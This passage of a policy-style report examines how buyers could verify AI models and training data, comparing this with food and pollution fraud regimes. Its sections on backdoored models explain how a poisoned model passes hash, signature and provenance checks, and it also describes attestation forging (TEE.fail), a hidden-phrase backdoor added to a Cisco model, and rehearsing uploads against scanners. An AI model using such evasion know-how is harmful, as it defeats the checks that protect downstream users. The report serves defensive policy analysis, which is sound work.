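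*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same work with and without protection on NVIDIA's newer B200 chips. Protection reduced the amount of work completed by 1% to 3% with well-configured software, and by 30% to 40% with standard settings. Asad and Grunseid both work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from a low figure. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that the performance loss on the H200 was high for short inputs and small batches of requests but fell as inputs and batches grew. A busy provider would therefore lose less performance per request than one with few customers.

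The customer has to trust the chip maker to protect its keys and design the hardware correctly. In 2025, researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that connects less than $1,000 of equipment to a server's memory and extracts the keys that sign attestation reports, which lets the attacker forge them. The attack requires physical access, which a dishonest provider with its own servers would have.

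The customer also needs the hash of the genuine weights. Anyone can calculate it for an open model, but only the developer can supply it for a closed one. The warehouse company's reseller probably doesn't have the weights, so the developer would have to provide the attestation for the reseller to pass on. Cai and colleagues consider trusted hardware a promising way to detect substitution, but only if providers adopt it.

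### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof of inference can show which weights produced an answer without requiring trust in the chip maker. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then sends each answer with a proof that those weights produced it. The proof expresses the model's arithmetic as equations and tests them at random points, where an incorrect calculation would almost certainly fail.

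These proofs used to be extremely slow. *DiFR* cites a 2025 system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for Llama-2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. *Sable* (2026) reports 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per parameter and token for a model with 32 billion parameters. That is 15 to 24 milliseconds per token, or up to 24 seconds for a thousand tokens.

This is still much slower than running the model. Reading a prompt takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so a GPU that performs 200 trillion operations a second would need about 0.3 milliseconds per token. The proof would take roughly 50 to 75 times as long. A provider could save time by proving only a few answers, which the customer chooses at random after receiving them. If a reseller swapped the model on 20% of requests, 14 such checks would have a 95% chance of exposing it.

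*Sable*'s proofs do not hide the weights, so they are unsuitable for closed models. *Sable* also cites a system called FlashProve, which does hide them and takes 0.56 picoseconds per token for each parameter the model actually uses. A follow-up, *FlashProve-Next* (2026), is designed for commercial APIs and ties the provider to one set of weights when it publishes the commitment.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a check that needs much less computation, in which the provider commits to all the intermediate results and then reveals a sample of them. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B with zkLLM, an older system. The method is weaker because it assumes that the intermediate results of different models can be told apart.

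Proofs of training are less practical. Proof-of-learning has to tolerate small rounding differences when an auditor repeats part of the training, and attacks published in 2022 exploited this tolerance. A forger who already has the finished weights can invent earlier versions and adjust the training data so that each version appears to lead to the next, with less computation than real training. Choi and colleagues' procedures caught these attacks but may miss newer ones.

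A full cryptographic proof would leave no such tolerance, but the time it takes to produce depends on how much training it covers. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that producing a proof for 512 tokens takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with one to two billion parameters. At 50 seconds per 512 tokens, proving a 260-billion-token training run would take one machine about 800 years. Auditors would therefore have to check a sample, which could easily miss a few hundred poisoned documents.

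### One backdoored model, every check passed

Suppose the person who uploaded the coding model trained it on a dataset containing poisoned examples, then supplied every kind of evidence described above. The table compares this with two other ways the company could end up with a backdoored model.

| Check | An intruder replaces the published model | The uploader plants the backdoor | The uploader is deceived by a data vendor |
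|---|---|---|---|
| Hash and signature | Detects the replacement | Passes | Passes |
| Component list | Detects it only if the list includes the model's hash | Passes, with a harmless name for the poisoned dataset | Passes, and names the poisoned dataset |
| Build record | Detects the replacement | Passes | Passes |
| Trusted hardware or proof of inference | Detects the replacement if the company knows the original's hash or commitment | Passes | Passes |
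| Proof of training | Detects the replacement | Passes if the poison is in the declared data | Passes |

A complete proof of training would expose an uploader who, like Zeng and colleagues, edited the weights after training. The uploader can avoid detection by poisoning the declared training data instead.

Das (2026), a security researcher, reports building something similar by adding 136 kilobytes of new weights to a security model from Cisco, which created a backdoor that responds to a hidden phrase. He says the result passes a hash comparison and every provenance check in current use, presumably because the original files are unchanged. The work was a demonstration, and he disclosed it to Cisco.

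After somebody discovered the backdoor, a signature would still make it hard for a named publisher to deny releasing the model, and an honest component list would lead investigators to the vendor's other customers.

### Certificates and blockchain in food

Food certificates have the same weakness. Randy Constant, an American grain dealer, had genuine organic certification for some of the land he farmed. For years he used it to sell ordinary grain as organic, in a fraud that prosecutors valued at more than $142 million. The certificate did not show where the grain in a particular truck came from.

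A blockchain is a shared record that participants can add to but can't easily change. In *Food fraud is a growing economic and health issue*, Gepp and Tiwari describe hopes that it will let shops and customers trace food to its origin. A blockchain can prevent somebody from rewriting a delivery record later, but not from entering a false one. The same article mentions that in 2023 investigators in Spain and Italy seized 260,000 litres of olive oil that sellers had diluted with poorer oil and labelled as virgin or extra virgin. If a producer recorded such oil as extra virgin on a blockchain, the blockchain would preserve the false record.

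In a trial with IBM, Walmart used blockchain to reduce the time needed to trace a package of sliced mangoes from almost seven days to 2.2 seconds. Faster tracing would help in a recall, but Gepp and Tiwari cite no study showing that fraud fell after companies adopted blockchain. They also list obstacles such as missing international standards and the cost to small producers. The Chinese market data that Yang and colleagues studied isn't encouraging for traceability in general, since traceable samples failed inspection more often than untraceable ones, though the two groups may have contained different foods.

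AI records have an advantage over food records because a hash ties a record to one exact file, while a dishonest trader can pour different oil into a certified drum. But in both cases, somebody has to check the original claim against the product.

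## Which verification regimes have reduced deliberate fraud?

Auditors chosen and paid by the seller have a reason to find nothing wrong. The best evidence on how to fix this comes from a randomised experiment on factory pollution in India, in which a new way of hiring and checking auditors cut false reports by about 80%. The evidence from food is weaker. Lead disappeared from turmeric samples in Bangladesh after a government campaign, and horse meat became much rarer in European beef products. Testing did not end honey fraud in Europe, where sellers switched to syrups that the older standard test can't detect.

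### Auditors who work for the factory

In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, introduced yearly audits for factories likely to cause heavy pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the plant's air and water pollution, and report to the state regulator. The rules were strict on paper. The regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports, no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a plant that filed no report could lose its water and electricity.

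*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the regulator, the auditors and the plants all considered the audit results unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

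The team worked with the regulator on all 473 plants that needed such an audit in two industrial regions. It randomly chose 233 plants for a new system in 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant could not choose another.
- A central fund paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
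- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeat measurements are called backchecks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The team calculated accuracy by comparing each reading with its backcheck:

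difference = (auditor's reading − backcheck reading) ÷ standard deviation of backcheck readings

It then averaged the differences over nine measures of air and water pollution. A plant's pollution can change between two visits, so one mismatch doesn't prove that an auditor lied, but honest differences should mostly cancel out over many readings. Checking one visit in five also made regular lying risky. If the colleges chose visits independently, an auditor who invented the readings from ten visits had an 89% chance of a backcheck on at least one of them (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

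### What happened to the reports and the pollution

Auditors under the old system made up results. For dust and soot, they reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, and 73% of their readings fell just below it, between 75% and 100% of the limit. When the engineering colleges measured the same plants, 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, almost 85% of the auditors' readings met the standard, compared with about 56% of the colleges' readings. From this difference, auditors are estimated to have falsely reported 29% of readings as legal.

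The new system reduced that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. It did not end false reporting, since auditors still reported too many dust readings just below the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a legal reading under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from more honest firms signing up.

About six months after the last audits, the team measured pollution at plants in both groups, including plants that had never filed an audit. Readings were 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants under the new system. A fall of that size in biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution, would be about 43 milligrams per litre. Plants that discharged without further treatment had an average reading of 191, and the limit was 30.

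This second result is less certain than the first. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When the team capped the highest 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations, although the team had good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could also be due to chance.

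The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because truthful reports put them at greater risk of punishment. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70% of cases when a plant emitted more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% when a plant exceeded the limit by less than half.

The same project also tested whether more inspections would help. A second report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), describes how the team hired retired staff of the regulator to double government inspections at randomly chosen plants, from about two a year to four. The regulator cited these plants for more violations and threatened more of them with closure. Pollution fell by about 0.1 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. These preliminary results don't show that inspections had no effect. Duflo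 and colleagues think the effect was weak because several steps separated an inspection from a punishment.

The team introduced the first three changes together, so their separate effects are unknown. When the accuracy bonus began a year later, the pollution levels that auditors reported under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations. This suggests the bonus helped, but something else could have changed at the same time. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges doing the backchecks might eventually collude with the auditors.

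They estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, though the benefit figure depends mostly on assumptions about the harm that pollution causes. A polluting factory isn't cheating a customer, so the experiment is more relevant to dishonest auditors than to dishonest sellers. It shows that a trained, certified auditor may invent results for one client and report accurately on another, depending on who hires them and whether anyone checks their work.

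### Turmeric in Bangladesh

Undark's *The Vice of Spice* (2023) traces the spread of lead chromate in Bangladeshi turmeric to a 1988 flood that darkened the crop. Processors used the yellow pigment to hide the damage, and buyers came to expect the colour. Mohammad Abdullah Sheikh, a trader who used the pigment for most of his career, told Undark that some wholesalers would not buy turmeric without it. He didn't know exactly how harmful it was until researchers visited him in 2019.

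The researchers, from Stanford University and icddr,b, a health research centre in Bangladesh, had found high levels of lead in the blood of pregnant women in areas with no obvious source. Lead comes in several isotopes, forms of the metal with slightly different weights, and their proportions vary with where the lead was mined. The proportions in the women's blood most closely matched those in turmeric and the pigment. Dust at the mills contained roughly equal amounts of lead and chromium, which showed that someone had used lead chromate.

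Stanford Medicine Magazine's *The spice sellers' secret* describes the campaign that followed between September and December 2019. The researchers and officials gave their findings to the press, met leading traders and put up 50,000 notices. The government said it would prosecute people for adulterating turmeric, and the prime minister discussed the problem on television. In December, The Financial Express reported that the government also planned to limit imports of lead chromate.

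Food safety officials then raided Shyambazar, the country's largest wholesale spice market, with soldiers and a television crew. Jenna Forsyth, who led the research, called the raid "law enforcement theater". The officials used a handheld X-ray fluorescence analyser, which cost about $40,000. It fires X-rays at a sample and identifies the metals in it from the X-rays they give off. The operator could tell in about a minute whether a bag of turmeric contained lead. The officials seized nearly 2,000 pounds of turmeric, and a mobile court fined two wholesalers a total of 800,000 taka, more than $9,000, on the spot.

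The share of market samples with detectable lead fell from 47% in September 2019 to 5% in early 2020 and to zero in 2021. Researchers found pigment at 30% of the polishing mills they visited in 2017 and at none in 2021. Blood lead in 15 mill workers had fallen by a median of 30% after 16 months.

The comparison had no control group, so it can't rule out other causes of the fall. But traders had used the pigment for decades and most stopped within a few months of the campaign, so a coincidence seems unlikely. In eastern India, where the authorities banned lead in turmeric without steady enforcement, the pigment remained common. The workers' blood also provides a check on the market samples, because traders who had just watched a raid might have hidden their coloured turmeric from anyone collecting samples.

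It is much harder to say which part of the campaign worked. Some traders may have stopped because they feared a fine, and others because they learned they were poisoning people. One of the fined wholesalers, Shoraf Ali Biswash, had been feeding coloured turmeric to his own family and stopped when he heard about the health effects. Information can change the behaviour of a cheat who doesn't know the product is dangerous, but it would do little to stop a seller who already knows about the harm to customers and doesn't mind.

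The crackdown could also have harmed honest sellers. Mohammad Mosharof Khokon, another trader at Shyambazar, told Undark he worried that he might lose his business if the machine made a mistake. On-the-spot fines leave little time for a second test, so the first test needs to have a low rate of false positives.

### Did the improvement last?

An Undark reporter who visited the market in March 2023 found no sign of a second raid. She bought three samples, and none contained a worrying amount of lead. Three samples are too few to show much. If 30% of the market's turmeric had again contained lead, three random samples would still all be clean about a third of the time (0.7³). Syeda Sarwar Jahan, who headed the food safety agency during the campaign, warned that one conviction would not be enough, because she had seen people reoffend.

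In 2026, Forsyth and colleagues wrote that the improvement in Bangladesh had lasted "for several years" and that the campaign had cost less than $1 million. They appear to rely on the same samples, which were last collected in 2021. They also mention that lead levels in spices and blood fell after a similar campaign in the country of Georgia. Luby Lab's *Assessing Lead in Spices* describes a follow-up project in Bangladesh from 2022 to 2025, with new tests at markets and mills, but gives no turmeric results.

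Blood tests on children offer some indirect evidence. According to the Center for Global Development's *Cautious Signs of Progress on Lead Exposure in Bangladesh*, a 2025 national survey found that 38% of children had lead levels at which the World Health Organization recommends action. In the region around the capital, the share among young children had fallen from over 75% in 2022 to 65%. Both regional figures come from after the turmeric campaign, so they can't measure its immediate effect. The decline may also reflect the recent closure of some illegal smelters, since battery recycling is another large source of lead in Bangladesh.

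Even if lead has stayed out of turmeric, traders may have started using another colouring. Forsyth and colleagues found in interviews in India that traders there also used lead-free substances, including food colourings. *A scoping review of turmeric adulteration based on data from six continents* reports that 15.8% of 947 commercial samples from India contained metanil yellow, an industrial dye that a lead test would not detect. The Bangladeshi results are therefore good evidence that people were eating less lead, but weaker evidence that traders had stopped disguising poor turmeric.

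### Horse meat in beef

In early 2013, after inspectors found horse meat in products sold as beef, European countries carried out more than 7,000 tests. They tested beef products for horse DNA and horse meat for phenylbutazone, a veterinary painkiller. Officials took the beef samples mainly from shops, and the European Union paid 75% of the cost, according to EUbusiness (2013). Officials found horse DNA in 4.6% of the beef products and phenylbutazone in about 0.5% of the horse carcasses.

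The countries repeated the DNA tests between April and July 2014. The European Commission reports that only 0.61% of 2,622 samples tested positive. FoodNavigator's *EU horsemeat testing shows improvement* (2014) reports 16 positive results across seven countries. If the rate had stayed at 4.6%, the second round would have found about 120 positives, so chance can't explain the fall.

The tests were cheap for a programme covering 31 countries. In its decision to fund the second round, the European Commission estimated the cost at €120 per test, which comes to about €315,000 for all 2,622. A DNA test is also specific, because beef contains no horse DNA unless horse meat has got into it. But the test can't show who put the horse meat there, and a product that passes could still contain another cheap meat.

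These figures show that the fraud became less common, but not that official testing caused the decline. The first round took place during a scandal, when shops and manufacturers had a strong reason to drop suspect suppliers. National authorities also began sharing suspected cases through a new Food Fraud Network. No country stayed out of the programme to serve as a comparison, and the two rounds may have covered different products. The official reports also don't link the decline to penalties.

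### Honey and the next syrup

Honey is the clearest example of sellers adapting to a test, the standard carbon test for corn and cane syrup. The European Union tested honey between 2015 and 2017 and found about 14% of it suspicious. In a later operation, "From the Hives", it took 320 samples from imports at its borders between late 2021 and early 2022. According to Ingredients Network's *Almost half of all EU honey imports are adulterated* (2023), 147 of these (46%) were suspicious.

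The Joint Research Centre (2023), the European Commission's scientific service, concluded that sellers had replaced the older syrups with ones made mostly from rice, wheat or sugar beet. The standard test had apparently driven out the adulterants it could detect. Buyers gained little, because they were still paying honey prices for syrup.

The increase from 14% to 46% doesn't mean that honey fraud tripled. The second round used a wider range of methods, and the Ingredients Network article quotes the Joint Research Centre as saying that better detection may explain the difference. The rounds also tested different honey. The first included honey from EU member states, and about 20% of the blends of EU honeys were suspicious, while the second covered only imports. A suspicious result also doesn't prove fraud, and the Joint Research Centre warns against applying its figures to other times or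 places.

When the Finnish Food Authority summarised the results, investigators suspected 37 businesses of involvement and the authorities had penalised seven. Some of the other cases may still have been open. China had the most suspicious samples (66 of 89), but all ten samples from Britain were suspicious too. The samples are too few to show much about any one country's honey, and the syrup may not have been added in the country that shipped the honey.

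China's controls on milk after 2008 are harder to assess. Levi and colleagues say farms were using a substitute for melamine in 2011, which suggests that cheats adapted there too, but one case doesn't show how common adulteration was before or after the new controls.

### Five features compared

The table compares the four cases with usable measurements. The entries for Gujarat describe the new system.

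| | Gujarat audits | Bangladesh turmeric | EU horse meat | EU honey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid the testers? | A central research fund | The government and researchers | National governments and the EU | Public authorities |
| Were tests unannounced? | Backchecks were, ordinary audits were not | The raid apparently was | Manufacturers probably had no warning of samples from shops | Unclear |
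| Was the test cheap and specific? | Specific to each pollutant, but a full audit cost about $900 | Yes, about a minute per bag once officials had the device | Yes, about €120 | No, it took several methods and gave only grounds for suspicion |
| Did penalties follow? | Mostly for the worst polluters | Yes, on the spot, but in only one raid | No figures | For 7 of 37 suspected businesses at the time |
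| Could cheats change the adulterant? | No, the rules named the pollutants | Yes, to another dye | Yes, to another cheap meat | Yes, and they did |
| Measured change | False reports of compliance fell by 80% | Samples with lead fell from 47% to 0% | Positive samples fell from 4.6% to 0.61% | Suspicious samples rose from 14% to 46%, with better tests |

The evidence is strongest on who pays the auditor, because the Gujarat team assigned plants to the two systems at random. But it supports the reforms as a package, not the change in payment alone. Duflo and colleagues argue that the reforms depend on each other. Without backchecks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and also take a bribe from the plant. If plants could still choose their auditors, backchecks would be less effective, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. In the honey case, public authorities ran the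 tests and still found widespread signs of fraud, so independent testing alone is not enough.

There is reasonable evidence that penalties matter. In Gujarat, the plants that faced the harshest penalties cleaned up the most, while doubling the number of inspections had no clear effect on pollution. Bangladesh banned lead in turmeric but didn't enforce the ban for several years, and little changed until officials started seizing turmeric and issuing fines. But nobody varied the penalties at random in either place, so other differences could have contributed.

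Surprise plausibly matters, but none of these cases tests it. Even under the new system in Gujarat, auditors arranged their visits with the plants in advance, so a plant could have run its filters harder that day. Only the checks on the auditors came without warning, and there is tentative evidence that these checks had an effect of their own. Late in the experiment, the colleges also backchecked plants under the old system, and recently checked auditors reported more accurately at other plants under that system. The raid in Bangladesh may have worked partly because traders didn't know when officials would return, but it came with too many other measures to isolate that effect.

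The case for cheap, specific tests is similar. Officials in Bangladesh could test a bag and punish the seller on the same day, while inspectors in eastern India waited nearly two weeks for laboratory results. Same-day testing probably made enforcement easier, though the two places differed in many other ways. A specific test also makes a penalty easier to justify, because a seller can more easily dispute a result that is only "suspicious".

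Honey fraud provides direct evidence that sellers change adulterants to get around a test, and the 2011 milk case also suggests this. How much this matters to the buyer depends on what the test measures. Lead is harmful, so turmeric becomes safer even if a trader replaces the lead with a harmless food colouring. But corn syrup is only one of many ways to dilute honey, and a buyer is no better off if the seller switches to rice syrup.

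## How much of such a regime exists for AI?

Only parts of such a regime exist for AI. As of December 2026, model hubs scan uploads for malware, government institutes test powerful models for dangerous abilities, and developers who offer models in the European Union must publish a summary of their training data. But no public body appears to buy AI products already on sale and check that they match their labels, as food inspectors do with food.

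### Scanning by model hubs

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the hub runs every file through ClamAV, a free antivirus program, whenever somebody changes a repository. Cisco, which develops ClamAV, has extended it to detect unsafe code in common model formats. The hub also displays results from outside scanners. VirusTotal (2025), a malware-checking service, joined them in October 2025. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that the company's scanner gained four detection modules after it joined in October 2024.

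These scanners look for harmful code in the files. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* explains that JFrog's scanner analyses any code it finds, because code inside a model file isn't always malicious. VirusTotal names data poisoning and hidden backdoors among the threats, but the tools it lists examine code and file formats. The hub's scanner descriptions mention no test for backdoors in the weights, so the warehouse software company's coding model could pass every scan and still have a backdoor.

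Uploaders don't choose or pay the scanners, so they can't pick a lenient one. But an attacker can run ClamAV on their own computer and alter a file until it passes. The penalties are light. When a scanner finds an unsafe file, Hugging Face warns users and advises the owner to remove it, which does little if the owner planted the malware. New scanners can also arrive late. Researchers showed in February 2026 that poisoned chat templates passed the scans, and the malware found in November still got through the same gap.

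### Government institutes and independent evaluators

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both funded by taxpayers, test leading models for abilities such as hacking and try to get past the models' safeguards. Neither is a regulator, and developers usually give them access voluntarily before a release. The tests are therefore rarely a surprise, and customers may later receive a different version from the one tested.

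The American centre has also tested products already available. In September 2025, it reported that agents running on a DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely than agents on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so a tester doesn't need the company's help. This testing was close to a food inspection, although an American agency has its own interests when it tests a Chinese competitor.

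METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it depends on them for access to unreleased models.

None of these organisations appears to routinely check downloaded models for backdoors or APIs for substituted models. TrojAI, the American backdoor-detection programme, came closest, but it tested detectors on models that evaluators had prepared rather than on models in use.

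### Private tests for substitution

Academics and model makers do most of the testing for substitution. The shadow API researchers bought access as ordinary customers, so the sellers had no warning. Moonshot AI checks the companies that host its model.

Commercial benchmarking companies also catch some problems. In August 2025, Artificial Analysis tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on the same mathematics competition across different hosts. The model scored about 93% on several hosts but 80% on Microsoft's Azure. Microsoft staff traced the gap to outdated software that did not apply the setting for how long the model reasons.

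Publicity can put pressure on a company like Microsoft, but hardly on an anonymous reseller. The tests also depend on research grants or on companies with a stake in the result, and nobody has to repeat them after a paper is published.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's *Article 15*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter them. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that poison training data or pre-trained components. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides on loans as high-risk.

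Developers were due to comply from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. One reason for the delay was a shortage of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk AI had been published, on quality management. So no company has to follow the poisoning rule yet, and there is still no official standard for how to meet it.

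The wording also fits sabotage better than fraud, because a vendor that passes off a chatbot's labels as human work isn't attacking anybody's system. Article 10 of the same law, which applies from the same dates, comes closer to addressing fraud. It requires developers of high-risk systems to have procedures covering where their data came from.

The rules on documenting training data already apply. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires providers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content. Providers must also keep technical documentation for the authorities, although most open models are exempt from this second requirement.

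Providers have had to summarise the training data of new models since 2 August 2025, and must do so for older models by 2 August 2027. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains what they must disclose, including large public datasets, machine-generated data and the top 10% of the web domains they scraped. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) adds that the Commission can also evaluate models and restrict access to them.

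Approaching penalties seem to have prompted more providers to publish summaries of their training content. In January 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only four summaries and a similar document from Microsoft, with none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. When enforcement began in August, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* covered 39 summaries, and the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* later raised the number found to 80. Part of the increase may come from better searching, since providers often put the summaries on hard-to-find pages.

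Blankvoort and colleagues graded the five early documents against 242 criteria. The Swiss Apertus models got an A for transparency, and Microsoft's Phi-4 got a D. In response to the template's question about public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The graders had only the documents, so a document containing careful lies could have scored well.

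Regulators won't routinely compare the summaries with the data either. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* says the Commission will not audit the content itself but can act on complaints and on alerts from a panel of independent experts.

The AI Office, which enforces these rules within the Commission, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* notes that the office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other people's models. An employee who knows that a data summary is false could use the whistleblower channel to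 report it, even when no outsider could prove it.

The Act does little to help the warehouse company. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes responsible for it only if the modification takes more than a third as much computing as the original did. Most fine-tunes take far less, so whoever uploaded the coding model probably doesn't have to publish a summary. The data vendor doesn't supply a model, and regulators would struggle to fine an anonymous reseller.

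California has a similar disclosure law. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic responded with broad descriptions that did not identify particular datasets.

### False claims and government contracts

Ordinary laws against deception also cover AI. In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of machine-written text as 98% accurate. Independent testing put its accuracy on general text at 53%, little better than guessing. The settlement barred the company from making accuracy claims without evidence. The same year, American prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with defrauding investors by claiming that AI completed purchases that people were making by hand.

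Most of the shadow APIs had no identifiable owner, which would complicate even the seemingly easier case of a reseller that knowingly sold GLM-4-9B as GPT-5.

Governments can set conditions when they buy AI. An April 2025 White House memo tells American agencies to keep monitoring the AI they buy and to have vendors announce new AI features in advance. The defence act Congress passed that December instructs the Pentagon to develop security requirements for AI suppliers, covering risks such as data poisoning. Britain's voluntary AI cyber security code, also from 2025, asks developers to publish hashes of model components, and the EU offers public buyers voluntary template contract clauses on documentation and audits. None of these measures appears to require a government buyer to test whether it is getting the model it ordered.

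The table rates the main controls on the five features from the food and pollution cases.

| Control | Who pays the tester? | Surprise | Test quality | Penalties | Adapts to new tricks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub scans | The hub and its partners | Every upload is scanned, but attackers can rehearse | Useful for malware; no known test of weights | Mostly warnings | Yes, but sometimes late |
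| Government institutes | Taxpayers | Rare | Designed for dangerous abilities, not adulteration | None of their own | Yes, for dangerous abilities |
| Substitution audits | Grants, or companies with a stake | Usually | Good for large swaps, weaker for partial ones | Bad publicity | Yes, if testers write new questions |
| EU training summaries | Providers write their own | None | Nobody routinely checks the data | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Little, because the template is fixed |

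### What is missing

An AI inspectorate could start by buying products anonymously and at random. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes outside audits of companies that develop the most powerful models, but the idea of market tests for resellers, fine-tunes and datasets is an inference from food testing. Testing 500 API endpoints a month at $1 each would cost $6,000 a year in fees, plus the much larger cost of staff. A test that wrongly flagged 5% of honest sellers would produce up to 25 false alarms a month. A second test with unrelated errors would cut that to about one.

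Buyers also have nowhere to look up a suspicious model. The AI Incident Database collects news reports of harm from AI, and the non-profit MITRE lets companies share anonymised accounts of attacks. The EU's food alert system is more useful to a buyer because it identifies the product, the hazard and the country of origin. A similar register for AI could list each suspect model's file hash, the account that uploaded it, the evidence against it, and whether a second laboratory had confirmed the finding. Its staff would also need to compare weights to find fine-tunes of a bad model.

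Food laboratories calibrate their equipment on reference samples with certified contents. NIST, the American standards institute, sells infant formula for this purpose. A signed hash of the genuine file serves a similar purpose for an open model. Developers of closed models could give a public laboratory the genuine model's answers to a large set of unpublished questions and update them whenever the model changed. Researchers who can't buy from OpenAI could then ask the laboratory to test their reseller, without needing an official account.

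For data, the Coalition for Secure AI proposes a manifest listing each source, its hashes and its token counts. The manifest would also cover fine-tuning and validation data, which could allow outside audits. An auditor could use the token counts for a mass balance, but somebody would still have to check them against the data.

Testers could be paid through a system like the one in the Gujarat reforms. Developers and large resellers would contribute to a central fund, which would assign laboratories at random and have others repeat a fifth of the tests. A levy of 0.01% on $10 billion of annual API sales would raise $1 million a year. The fund could also run proficiency tests like the food industry's, in which laboratories analyse samples whose contents only the organiser knows. It would include deliberately backdoored models among those it sends out, to measure each laboratory's sensitivity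 and expose any that reported every model as clean.

Anonymous sellers need to have money at stake. A marketplace could require deposits from resellers, much like those researchers have proposed for auditors of AI skills. Buyers could also withhold payment until a test period ends, as Babich and Tang's work on suppliers suggests. An API contract could specify the test, the number of requests and the pass mark, and a neutral party would hold each month's payment until the results arrived. Agreeing on a pass mark may be difficult, since Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre found that companies struggle to get assurance about AI suppliers partly for lack of metrics and standards.

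The amount to hold back depends on how often the test catches cheating. Suppose the warehouse company's data vendor could save $10,000 on a $25,000 delivery by using a chatbot, and checks on payroll and working times would catch this half the time. If the vendor had nothing else to lose, the company would need to hold back more than $20,000, or 80% of the price, to make cheating unprofitable. If the checks caught it 90% of the time, about $11,100 would be enough. The company could hold back less from a vendor that hopes to renew its contract. This approach doesn't work for the free coding model, because there is no payment to hold back.

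### Objections and replies

Small developers may not be able to afford inspections. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) cites a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 for bringing certain high-risk systems into line with the AI Act, which could exceed a small project's budget. But that figure covers far more than tests for adulteration, and an inspection scheme could base its fees on revenue. The Act already requires less of smaller firms, which need to list only the top 5% of scraped domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

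Volunteers who publish models might stop, or move to a hub with no checks, if every upload required paperwork. A hub could avoid this by checking models itself, and only the popular ones. If it tested the 10,000 most downloaded models and the test performed as well as Bulut's did on very small models, it would wrongly flag about 220, few enough to investigate individually. An attacker could avoid the test by keeping a model out of the top 10,000, but would then reach fewer people, although an intelligence service may need only one victim.

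Companies that keep their weights secret won't want inspectors to hold copies, because thieves might target them. Tests for substitution need only answers from the genuine model, not its weights. For other tests, inspectors could work on the developer's own machines. The AI Act lets the Commission request access to a model through an API or other technical means, including source code, and requires the Commission to protect trade secrets. An inspector with only API access couldn't run most of the backdoor tests.

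The objection that the tests are too weak to support penalties is harder to answer. Fining every developer whose model a scanner flagged would punish many honest ones. Regulators could instead treat a flag as a reason to investigate, and penalize only what they can prove, such as false payroll records or an API that repeatedly fails to match the advertised model. They could also fine companies that refuse to hand over records, which requires no test.

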